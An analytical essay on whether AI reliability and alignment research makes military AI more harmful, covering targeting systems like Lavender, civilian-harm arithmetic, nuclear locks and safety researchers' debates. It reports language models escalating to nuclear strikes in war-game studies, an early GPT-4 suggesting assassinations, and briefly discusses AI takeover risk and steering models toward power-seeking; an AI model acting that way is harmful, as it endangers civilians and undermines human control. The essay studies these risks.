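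Urgency raises the threshold as well. If a war or an arms race doubles the benefit to B = 2, the owner's threshold rises from 5% to 10%. The owner then fields a weapon with an 8% failure rate, even if safety research has not made it more reliable.

The model fits all of these cases, but that is only weak evidence for it, because someone who chooses B and Cp after the fact can fit it to almost any decision. A real test would be a case in which officials set a maximum failure rate in advance, held a weapon back because it exceeded that rate, and fielded it once it improved. No such case seems to be public.

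Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, offer a different explanation in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Since the Cold War, nuclear and defence engineers have used accepted limits on risk and established methods for showing that a system meets them. AI has no such agreed limits. The paper argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own risk tolerances, which they justify by citing an arms race and speculative existential dangers. It says these groups have also replaced established methods and terms with vaguer ones, which it calls "safety revisionism". As a result, it argues, militaries adopt AI faster and under lower standards of assurance.

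This could happen with the word "safety". An engineer who certifies reactors calls a system safe when documented evidence shows that dangerous failures are rarer than a stated limit. An AI company may call a model safe because it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. An official who hears that a model has passed its safety tests could easily think it meets the engineer's standard. Guest and colleagues worry about a similar problem they call safety-washing, in which developers do work that looks like safety research but does little to reduce risk.

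Official language partly supports this criticism. Directive 3000.09 refers to "acceptable levels" of failure without specifying any, and the June memorandum sets no numbers for its four properties. But the memorandum defines reliability almost exactly as the international standard does, and it ordered the government to develop standard tests. Both suggest an attempt to keep established methods, though the tests will matter only if a bad result can stop a deployment.

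Khlaaf and West's argument has a different implication for researchers than the dangerous valley, where a real drop in the failure rate leads to the harm. In their account, officials respond to safety claims that nobody has properly tested, so the failure rate may not have changed at all. If they are right that armies will field unreliable systems anyway, a real improvement is more likely to help. With B at 2 and the weapon already in service, cutting the failure rate from 8% to 3% reduces society's loss from 6 per use to 1. The greater danger would then come from researchers and companies who claim more reliability than they have demonstrated.

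## Whether more reliable weapons do less harm

Spillover from safety research into weapons is harmful only if better weapons make things worse. Many people expect them to make things better, because a weapon that makes fewer mistakes should kill fewer bystanders. That is nearly always true of a single strike, but an army that trusts its weapons may also strike more often.

### Strikes times harm per strike

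Total civilian harm H is the number of strikes N times the average harm per strike h:

H = N × h.

Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a month. Ten hit the wrong target and kill four civilians each, while the other 90 kill none, so 40 civilians die each month, an average of 0.4 per strike. New software then halves the error rate to 5% and lets the staff prepare enough targets for 300 strikes a month. The average falls to 0.2 deaths per strike, but the monthly total rises to 60. Halving the deaths per strike reduces total deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

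This flatters the software, because correct strikes also kill bystanders. If each correct strike kills 0.2 civilians on average, the monthly toll roughly doubles.

| | Strikes | Killed in mistaken strikes | Killed in correct strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 × 4 = 40 | 90 × 0.2 = 18 | 58 |
| After | 300 | 15 × 4 = 60 | 285 × 0.2 = 57 | 117 |

But a faster campaign may end sooner. If the air force wins in one month at the new pace rather than three at the old one, 117 civilians die instead of 174.

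Much depends on what was limiting the number of strikes. An air-defence battery fires only when something flies towards it, so better recognition doesn't give it more missiles to shoot at. An air force with plenty of bombs and too few targets will strike more as soon as software finds more targets. (The dangerous valley is the extreme case, in which better reliability raises N from zero.)

### Guided bombs

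The spread of guided bombs is the nearest historical test. About 8% of the munitions that the US-led coalition used against Iraq in 1991 were guided, compared with about 68% in the 2003 invasion. Yet estimates of the civilians killed directly are similar, at about 3,500 for 1991, according to the demographer Beth Daponte, and about 3,750 for 2003, according to Carl Conetta of the Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group. The comparison is rough, because the coalition only expelled Iraq's army from Kuwait in 1991, whereas in 2003 its troops fought through cities to overthrow a government. Still, it suggests that an army's aims can affect civilian deaths as much as the accuracy of its weapons.

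A guided bomb also needs accurate coordinates. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US aircraft tried to kill the country's leaders in 50 strikes, often by locating their satellite phones. Human Rights Watch reported in *Off Target* (2003) that all 50 failed, and that the four it investigated killed 42 civilians. The phones gave a position only to within about 100 metres, so a bomb could land exactly where its crew aimed and still hit the wrong house.

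Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal found a similar problem in the later campaign against Islamic State. For *The Uncounted* (2017), they visited airstrike sites in northern Iraq and concluded that one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of the deaths seemed to result from poor or outdated intelligence. Their sample covered one part of the country, so the ratio may differ elsewhere, but with an undercount anywhere near that size, a military could not tell whether its strikes were getting safer. In an interview for Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), Khan argued that the Pentagon still obscures the truth about civilian deaths.

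### Lavender and the Gospel

For years, Israel's military had enough bombs to strike Gaza but too few targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that officers had once produced about 50 targets there a year, and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day. The system, called Habsora or the Gospel, identifies buildings and facilities that militants may be using, according to The Conversation. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, about ten weeks into the war. The military told reporters that the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Outsiders can't check this claim because, as the AI Now Institute points out, no evaluation of the Gospel or its companion system, Lavender, is public.

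Lavender marks people instead of buildings. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024, relying on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. Officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer, quoted in Longreads (2024), said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that rate, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

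The Israeli military disputes much of this. It called Lavender simply a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to the AI Incident Database. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The number of people Lavender marked is not the number the army attacked, and the 10% figure comes from the officers' account; no published test supports it.

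If the account is right, misidentification was probably not the main cause of civilian deaths. Fortune (2024) reports that the army accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative, and tended to bomb targets at home. Other software was used to determine when they had arrived, and some systems' estimates of how many other people were there were often wrong. If ten of 100 such strikes were aimed at the wrong man, and each strike also killed five bystanders, well below the reported limit, 10 + 500 = 510 civilians would die. Halving Lavender's errors would cancel the strikes on five wrongly listed men, leaving 5 + 475 = 480 deaths, a drop of 6%. Keeping the errors but limiting bystander deaths to an average of one per strike would leave 10 + 100 = 110 deaths, a drop of 78%.

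Abraham told Democracy Now! that he blames the combination of the targeting systems and an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. His sources described commanders who kept demanding more targets, and his article in *+972 Magazine* reported that the army used unguided bombs on junior operatives to save its precision weapons for more important ones. Finding targets faster may therefore have raised the harm per strike as well as the number of strikes, since the supply of precise bombs did not grow with the number of targets. Fortune reports that nearly 15,000 Palestinians were killed in the first six weeks, most of them women and children, but this toll includes every kind of attack, and outsiders cannot know how many of those people would have been killed without the software.

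### Civilian harm in Iran

Bad data led to the strike on the school in Minab on the first day of the 2026 Iran war. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, and rejected the possibility that a missile meant for a neighbouring military site had gone astray. On this account the missile worked as designed. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, a crime that doesn't require the attackers to have known that the building was a school.

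The mission made the same finding about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. The two attacks killed at least 178 civilians, according to The New Indian Express' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Earlier reports gave at least 168 dead at the school alone. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

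Old data might not have led to the strike if US personnel had heeded warnings that information in the target database was out of date. They ignored those warnings, according to CNN reporting that Σγούρδου (2026) relays in Greek in *CNN*. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reported that the UN investigators accused US forces of recklessness before both attacks. A more accurate model would not have helped people who disregarded warnings, but a rule blocking any strike based on an old database entry might have.

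The Pentagon's explanation could settle some of this. According to Shalev, the head of US Central Command said in May that its inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. But members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. The pace of the campaign, which the military credits partly to Claude and Maven, plausibly left less time to recheck old entries, though no public inquiry has established that it did.

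The wider toll in Iran is too uncertain to calculate harm per strike, so nobody can tell from it whether AI made the average strike more or less dangerous to civilians. A UN expert said on March 16 that over 1,000 civilians had reportedly died, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 61* (2026). That number covers both Israeli and American attacks, while the Pentagon's count of 13,000 strikes covers only American ones and runs to a later date.

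### The Patriot incidents

The Patriot air-defence system offers a clearer case of harm from unreliability. In March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, the first of three mistakes involving Patriots within two weeks. A day or two later a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. On April 2 a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the crew brought the launchers to readiness, apparently without realising that the battery was in a mode in which it would then fire automatically.

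The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare. Patriots faced nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks during the invasion, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Shooting down two friendly aircraft while facing only nine real attacks is a very poor record, even though it amounts to only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The rate was higher among sorties that came near a battery, since many never did.

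Better identification of friendly aircraft by the Patriot batteries would almost certainly have saved lives without causing other deaths. The number of missiles they had to shoot at depended on how many Iraq launched, so more reliable batteries would not have fired more often. The case for reliability research is strongest for defensive systems like this one.

The same mistake could do far more damage near a rival's border. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an autonomous patrol that takes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. They also worry that governments unsure what such weapons can do might seek out conflicts in which to test them. Better perception would reduce the risk of misreading warning shots, but it would not remove the temptation to test the weapons and might increase that temptation.

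### Language models in war games

A machine can also escalate a crisis without misperceiving anything. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders or their advisers.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered or gave way completely. Payne also built in accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen, and these occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

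In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, then had models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulate the same players. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling a model that its players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made surprisingly little difference to its choices.

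*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. In each run, eight copies of the same model each controlled an imaginary country for 14 turns, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The version of GPT-4 without instruction training was the most violent by a wide margin.

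That last result suggests that the training that made language models useful to military staffs also made them less likely to recommend a nuclear strike. But it is only one comparison, and the untrained model's results may only reflect trouble with the game's format.

None of these experiments can show how likely a real war is. The researchers chose the crisis and the available actions, no one would die, and the models may have treated the exercise as fiction, where nuclear wars are common. A real government would also have people between the model and the missiles. The 2024 models are long obsolete, and even the models Payne tested have successors. The experiments are more informative about what changes a model's behaviour. If a deadline alone makes a model much more aggressive, testers who examine it only in games without deadlines will misjudge how it would behave in a crisis. Better instruction-following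 would not necessarily help, because a model that faithfully pursues its leader's order to win may have good reason to escalate.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Bogosian, a former artillery soldier writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives one of the better defences of autonomous weapons. He argues that people who find killing by machine uniquely wrong idealise how soldiers kill. In artillery, an observer requests fire, a separate team checks the coordinates, and gun crews carry out the order, and none of them weighs the ethics of each death. When innocent people die, blame often falls on the commander whose procedures were at fault, and Bogosian thinks it could fall on a weapon's engineers in the same way.

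Defenders add that machines need not be afraid or vengeful, an argument the roboticist Ronald Arkin has made for years. In the accounts of Lavender, one Israeli officer who had lost people in the Hamas attack of October 7 preferred the software to a grieving soldier because "the machine did it coldly", and added, "And that made it easier." A machine's lack of emotion may prevent massacres committed in anger, but it may also make it easier for people to approve attacks they would otherwise have questioned.

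Bogosian also considers the objection that wars will become more common if governments no longer risk soldiers' lives. He finds the argument a little gross, since it relies on soldiers' deaths to restrain politicians and would also count against body armour and medics. It applies equally to drones with human pilots, so banning autonomy would not remove the problem. He adds that a clash between robots may be more likely to end peacefully than one that kills soldiers, because a country can pay for the machines it destroyed. Assuming that half of those killed in war are civilians, he calculates that robots would increase total casualties only if governments treat the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He admits that casualties could rise or fall.

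Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue by contrast that autonomous weapons would cause harms that greater reliability cannot prevent. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Such weapons would still make it politically easier to invade a weaker country, because fewer of the invader's own people would die. This effect would grow as better machine learning made the weapons more capable. The weaker side, unable to inflict casualties on the battlefield, might turn to terrorism and assassination. With fewer people present, journalists and civilian leaders would also find it harder to learn about war crimes.

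The two sides disagree mostly about how much more common wars would become, and the increase that would cancel out the lives saved depends on who has the machines. Suppose a war kills 10,000 people, half of them civilians. If machines replace the soldiers on both sides, 5,000 people die instead, and total deaths rise only if wars become more than twice as frequent. If only the invader has the machines, and its soldiers would have made up 500 of the dead, each war still kills 9,500 people, and an increase in frequency of just over 5% would cancel the benefit. Bogosian concedes something like this when he says robots would probably do more good in wars of national security and more harm in foreign interventions.

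Neither side has good evidence about how the frequency of war would respond. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point to past periods when one power dominated a new military technology, which sometimes brought more terrorism and low-level conflict, but those cases differ from AI in many ways. Their main remedy is to keep substantial numbers of people on the battlefield alongside the machines, and to require governments to publish reports on what their weapons do. Bogosian would rather see researchers help armed forces develop standards for safety and ethics, which he thinks could benefit civilian AI too. (He disclosed that he had started work on a research proposal for the US Army, and said it had not changed his views.)

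### Nuclear locks

The United States faced a similar question about safety technology for nuclear weapons, including whether to share it with an enemy. A nuclear weapon must always work when its government orders its use and never go off otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never problem because most ways of meeting one demand make the other harder to meet. A lock stops a thief or a rogue officer from using the weapon, but it can also jam or leave a crew without the code in a war.

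In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs under allied aircraft with a single American sentry on guard. Engineers at the US weapons laboratories proposed a coded switch, later known as a permissive action link (PAL), that would prevent anyone without the code from arming the weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these switches for nuclear weapons in Europe. Parts of the armed forces cared more that the weapons would always work when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later wrote that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

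American officials also wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about it. The Soviet Union later developed its own locks.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this decision and three others in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that governments want their rivals' weapons to be safe but fear that helping would reveal secrets or make a rival more confident, and that whether they help depends partly on the technology. The basic idea of a lock is simple enough to explain in a speech. More complex safety technology depends on practical know-how that experts pass on by working together, so sharing it takes years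 of contact and trust.

After the Cold War, American and Russian weapons scientists worked closely together and exchanged information on warhead safety and security under a 1994 agreement. Chinese scientists asked about locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration refused, fearing that an answer would reveal too much about American weapons. After 2001, the United States helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but apparently did not provide the locks. American officials worried about secrecy and treaty obligations, and Pakistani officials feared hidden switches that would let Washington disable their weapons.

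Expert contact with China used to be easier. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, power and civil nuclear safety soon after the opening of the early 1970s. Hecker, who once ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, describes the Chinese as eager to learn. In 2016 the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official work has since stopped, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit group that helped arrange unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026.

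### Readiness

A lock can increase danger in the same way as a better targeting system. A commander who fears theft or misuse of a weapon keeps it in a guarded depot, perhaps in pieces. Once it has a lock, he can send it to a forward base and keep it ready to fire. If locks cut each weapon's yearly chance of unauthorised use to a fifth but the army keeps ten times as many weapons on alert, the total risk doubles. Higher readiness also makes other accidents more likely, such as a launch the president orders because of a false alarm, which a lock can't prevent because the president has the code.

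It is hard to say how often this has happened. The weapons in Europe were already at forward bases when the locks arrived, so the locks made an existing deployment safer. They may also have removed the strongest argument for bringing the weapons home.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A method that makes an AI system do what its operator intends may also make it better at planning an attack, whereas a nuclear lock does not make a bomb more powerful or accurate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks and suggests that it may again be in the United States' own interest for its competitors to be safer. But it warns that helping China make AI safer could also advance China's capabilities. Cooperation may be safer if it covers risk management and incident reporting but leaves out technical methods. RAND also stresses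 that experts who talk now will find it easier to cooperate later, which fits Ding's findings.

The two kinds of weapon also differ in how often armies use them. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a lock's main benefit is preventing unauthorized use. Armies use targeting software and drones every day, and each improvement can change how many strikes they carry out. Solving the "always" half of the problem therefore has a drawback in AI that it has rarely had with nuclear weapons, because armies may use a system more if it works whenever they want it to.

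A lock is also much easier to check than a language model. Testers can enter a wrong code and see whether the weapon stays safe, but they can't try every situation in which a model might misread an order.

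## How safety researchers have argued about military use of their work

Unlike the engineers who designed locks for nuclear weapons, AI safety researchers often don't know whom they are working for, because they publish methods that anyone can use. They have written a fair amount about how those methods might do harm, but mostly about dangers other than military use, such as dictators misusing very powerful AI or companies building it too fast. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, whose paper is one of the most careful on the subject, mention autonomous weapons only in passing, as something armies might build because they fear their rivals will. Guest and colleagues make most of their remarks about military AI in footnotes.

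Some of this silence may be deliberate. Guest and colleagues suggest that keeping discussions of AI risk away from military uses may sometimes help. People tend to treat national security as a contest with one winner, so they argue about who gets dangerous AI instead of whether it is safe. Guest and colleagues also suggest telling defence officials, truthfully, that AI is often unreliable in ways that matter especially in war, which might make them reluctant to use it. That advice relies on unreliability to discourage military use, and successful reliability research would remove that reason for reluctance.

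Most of the general arguments therefore need some adapting before they apply to weapons, and a few lose much of their force.

### Alignment serves whoever controls the system

The simplest argument is what Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem.

1. An aligned system does what its principal wants.
2. Some principals want to do harm.
3. Alignment makes a system more useful to its principal and less likely to cause an accident that would hurt the principal too.
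4. Therefore, aligning a system with a harmful principal makes things worse.

Alignment can make misuse more effective when an AI's principal, the person or organization it is aligned with, wants to do harm. Guest and colleagues give the example of a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment helps to prevent harm when the person who wants to do it isn't the principal. OpenAI doesn't want ChatGPT to plan murders, so a ChatGPT that is better aligned with OpenAI will refuse more reliably. Guest and colleagues also cite a man who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave their names and a reason for each.

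This protection mostly disappears with weapons, because the army that uses the system is usually its principal, or else the customer whose wishes the developer is trying to meet. The second premise can hold even if the principal is not a tyrant. Guest and colleagues allow that misuse could include a principal who tries to act legally and ethically but is mistaken about how. Under that definition, a well-meaning army that accepts too many civilian deaths per strike is also a bad principal, and a better-aligned system would carry out its mistake more faithfully.

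The best reply is that an unaligned weapon is still dangerous. It may kill people whom even a bad principal would have spared, and a good principal needs alignment just as much. Guest and colleagues largely accept this. They listed four ways alignment work could backfire, ranked roughly, not rigorously, by how much harm they expected, and put the bad principal problem last. They expect alignment work to do a great deal of good if people deal with the four problems. But their ranking is for AI in general, most of which companies build for paying customers. A ranking for weapons might well put the bad principal problem first, because each side in a war sees the other as the bad principal, so nearly everyone can agree that a published method helps a bad principal.

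### A tradeoff instead of a dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung begin with a stronger claim by the philosopher Simon Friederich. He argues that a completely aligned AI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want, so if it is also far more capable than any human, its operators could dominate everyone else. Many safety researchers fear that a misaligned AI that capable would take control itself. Together, the two claims seem to pose a dilemma, because both aligned and misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe.

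The paper rejects the dilemma in its strict form. Let A be the group whose goals the AI shares. The people in danger are those outside A, so if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough for its operators to carry out a long and complicated plan with it. (The opposite could happen too, if partial alignment did little to prevent a takeover but made a single disastrous attack possible.)

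Neither way of avoiding this problem works well for weapons. A weapon that shared everyone's goals, including those of its targets, would rarely fire. A partly aligned system can often carry out a single strike, because that takes only a short plan.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with a person or group if its goals match theirs now, even if they later diverge, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching theirs as theirs change. Suppose an army has software that proposes targets, and the government signs a ceasefire. Dynamically aligned software stops proposing strikes, while statically aligned software keeps proposing them. Now suppose a general takes over the government and wants to attack protesters. The dynamically aligned software helps, but the statically aligned software does not, because its goals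 date from before the coup. The paper concludes more generally that dynamic alignment allows more misuse, while static alignment can quickly turn into misalignment.

Armies need dynamic alignment, since their targets and rules of engagement may change daily. In its AI Forge agenda, DARPA asks for models that remain predictable when the task, the context or "the operator intent" shifts. It is less clear whether current training produces dynamic or static alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that training a model to follow arbitrary instructions looks dynamic, while training it on a particular set of preferences looks static, and they leave the question open.

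They cite two families of techniques as evidence that the tradeoff exists in practice. Preference training can make a model more useful to everyone, including people with dangerous plans. Representation engineering edits a model's internal activity, as activation steering does. It can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but it can also do the reverse.

Misusing these techniques requires different levels of access to a model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to trick it. Retraining it on new preferences requires at least access to a service that lets customers adjust the model, and editing its internal activity requires access to the model itself. An army that runs an open model on its own computers can do all three.

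None of this measures how large the effect is, and the paper calls the matter "necessarily speculative". A technique that raises one risk can still be worth using if it lowers another by more. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 8%. If only one of the two can happen, the total risk falls from 15% to 12%. If misuse rises to 14% instead, the total rises to 18%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung speak of a tradeoff because the answer depends on these probabilities, which nobody knows. They add that some social measures, such as slowing a race between companies or countries, could reduce both risks at once.

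They suggest robustness research as a possible exception to the tradeoff, since it makes a system's behaviour more stable without changing its goals. This is plausible for a chatbot, because a robust model is harder to trick into helping a criminal. It fits weapons poorly, because an army wants its tank detector to perform stably under attack, and the Pentagon has already taken over tools from DARPA's robustness programme. A technique that is harmless in a chatbot can be dangerous in a drone, so a list of safe techniques for one may be wrong for the other.

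### Who receives the research

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because people can misuse any of them. Whether an advance helps humanity depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He concludes that researchers who want to do good need a social model, an explicit account of how people, companies and governments will use their results. He says he knows of no way to avoid this work.

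His main examples are about building AI. An obedient AI can help its user write the code for an unsafe one. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are making, and so make it faster. Critch adds that advances in alignment almost always speed up AI development, since companies can sell a product sooner if it does what customers want. (He doesn't regard this as always bad, and was glad that the public got to use GPT-4 so early.)

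A reader replied that Critch had presented his own beliefs about AI as though they exposed a logical mistake. If someone thinks AI is much more likely to destroy the world because its goals are hard to specify than because it obeys the wrong people, they would expect research on obedience to help on average, even without knowing who will use it. An obedient AI could still do terrible things, but the reader would describe that as a bad outcome despite successful alignment.

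This is a good reply, but its strength depends on which danger is bigger, and for most weapons the answer is fairly clear. A drone that recognises tanks won't end the world because someone described its goal badly. It may hit a bus by mistake or hit what a bad commander tells it to hit, and obedience research helps only with mistakes about what the commander meant. The reply is stronger for a general-purpose language model used by a targeting staff, because a later version might be capable enough to escape human control.

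Critch's argument is easier to apply to weapons than to most technologies. A researcher who publishes a method for finding vehicles in aerial images can list the few armies able to use it and ask whether a shortage of targets currently limits each one's strikes, while a researcher who publishes a method for chatbots has to guess how millions of people will use it. The answer about an army may be wrong, but it can at least be checked against what that army does.

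Another reader of Critch's essay proposed an exception for work that improves safety culture, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and demonstrations that alarm people. The exception seems partly right for weapons. A test that exposes a detector's failures in the tropics can keep it out of service there, though engineers can also use the results to fix the detector.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar point about interpretability by comparing it with the space race, which at its peak took 4.4% of the US federal budget. A friend explained the spending to the writer by pointing out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists who believed they were exploring space may have been improving missiles. The writer thinks companies now have a similar reason to fund interpretability, because people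 who can see inside a model can find its inefficiencies and make it more capable.

Some evidence supports the AI half of the comparison. Guest and colleagues cite a team that found a way for models to handle longer texts and wrote that its work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability research. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights matter much overall, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

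The rocket half of the analogy is weaker, because much of the technology moved from weapons to space travel. The United States had long-range missiles in service years before it sent anyone to the Moon, and some of its first astronauts rode on modified missiles. One commenter, who thought NASA's work had helped the military in several ways, conceded that spacesuits and life-support systems proved nearly useless for war, but added that this wouldn't have been clear at the time. The analogy is therefore a reason to look at each technique separately. It provides little evidence about interpretability in weapons, because the writer is worried about companies' next models, and DARPA describes the most promising methods as academic proofs of concept.

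### Military demand as a source of alignment research

Other researchers welcome military interest. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, a company that does alignment research alongside commercial work, made the case for it in February 2025, when officials in Washington had begun to associate the word "safety" with delay. *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) argues roughly as follows.

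1. Alignment techniques often make AI perform better. Leading companies adopted preference training because they could not compete without it.
2. Buyers will pay for systems that perform well and do as they are told.
3. Military research has turned expensive prototypes into cheap, dependable products before, as it did with precision guidance.
4. Therefore, the government should fund neglected alignment research, perhaps through programmes like DARPA's, and can expect both safer and more competitive AI.

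His main analogy for alignment is the F-16. Its designers wanted a light, agile fighter, and many officers thought this naive until the aircraft outfought heavier ones and air forces around the world bought it. He suggests that people could likewise come to see alignment as an obvious advantage instead of an idealistic constraint.

To support the first premise, Rosenblatt lists ten papers in which methods inspired by alignment improved performance. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong solutions to mathematical problems and reached top results with about 50,000 examples. In another, a model succeeded more often at planning tasks when it generated, combined and refined several plans. These gains are real, but a method for making better plans counts as alignment only under a very loose definition, and the premise is easiest to prove for the techniques that have least to do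 with preventing harm.

If alignment makes AI more capable and dependable, it will do the same for military AI. The argument therefore also supports the worry it is meant to ease, that alignment research will make weapons more effective. Militaries look for such gains, as when air forces bought the F-16 because it was better at shooting down other aircraft.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has described a civilian version of the same incentive. Nobody would want a robot house-cleaner until it understood what people mean by cleaning a house, so companies can't sell one without solving a small alignment problem. Garfinkel considers this good news because it gives companies a financial reason to do the work. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a weak solution might be enough to make the robot profitable, and that the profits would then pay for more powerful AI. The same objection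 applied to weapons describes the dangerous valley discussed earlier.

In March 2026 AE Studio announced AICRAFT, a small DARPA-funded project to put an idea of the company's founder into practice. It offered alignment researchers a team of engineers to test their ideas. The company thought the best researchers had more ideas than time. It would choose six researchers, who would each spend about two hours a week for two weeks directing the team and receive $1,000. The most promising pilot might continue for three more months. AE Studio said that, as far as it knew, this was the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment community, and it hoped that success would lead to much larger government investment.

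The announcement argued that the Pentagon's requirements would force progress on alignment, and so direct military money to the right problems, because an army can't field an AI that pursues hidden objectives or behaves differently when conditions change. The claim about hidden objectives is plausible, since no commander wants a weapon that pursues its own goals. But armies have fielded AI that behaves differently when conditions change. Project Maven's algorithms got much worse in snow and in unfamiliar countries, and the US military went on using Maven.

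### The argument on LessWrong

When AE Studio posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, a reader who described themselves as strongly anti-war objected that it didn't belong there. The reader argued that armies are the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, and that aligning AI with an army lets the army build AI that is as dangerous as possible, so people who care about safety should not help. They compared AE Studio to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference, and added that AI also needs firm moral principles of its own, such as a commitment to peace and lawful behaviour.

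One reply was that the military would build AI anyway. If alignment researchers refused military funding, the Pentagon would use whatever alignment work the remaining researchers could produce, which would be less and worse. On this view, a boycott brings about the outcome it was meant to prevent so that the researchers can avoid complicity.

The claim that the Pentagon will keep building AI is well supported. Its own rules require it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days, and when it fell out with Anthropic, it approved other suppliers. But a military can keep building AI and still use it for fewer things, or later. Unreliability seems to be one reason the United States keeps people in control of its offensive weapons. If so, better alignment would change where the military uses AI as well as how well the AI behaves. The reply depends on the assumption that only the behaviour changes.

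The reply also assumes that alignment researchers are hard to replace. If other people would do the same work just as well, neither refusing nor taking part changes the outcome. If they are hard to replace, their refusal might slow some projects down, which is what the objector wanted. The reply is strongest for the general-purpose models that the Pentagon adopts on a fixed schedule whatever their flaws, and weakest for weapons that won't be deployed until someone makes them dependable.

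The same reply was too quick to dismiss giving AI moral principles as a wish rather than a technical proposal. Its reason was that nobody can simply tell a training process to "be good", but developers already train models on written principles, and in one test most models refused more than 90% of requests to break the law of war. The bigger obstacle is that military customers tend to want fewer refusals.

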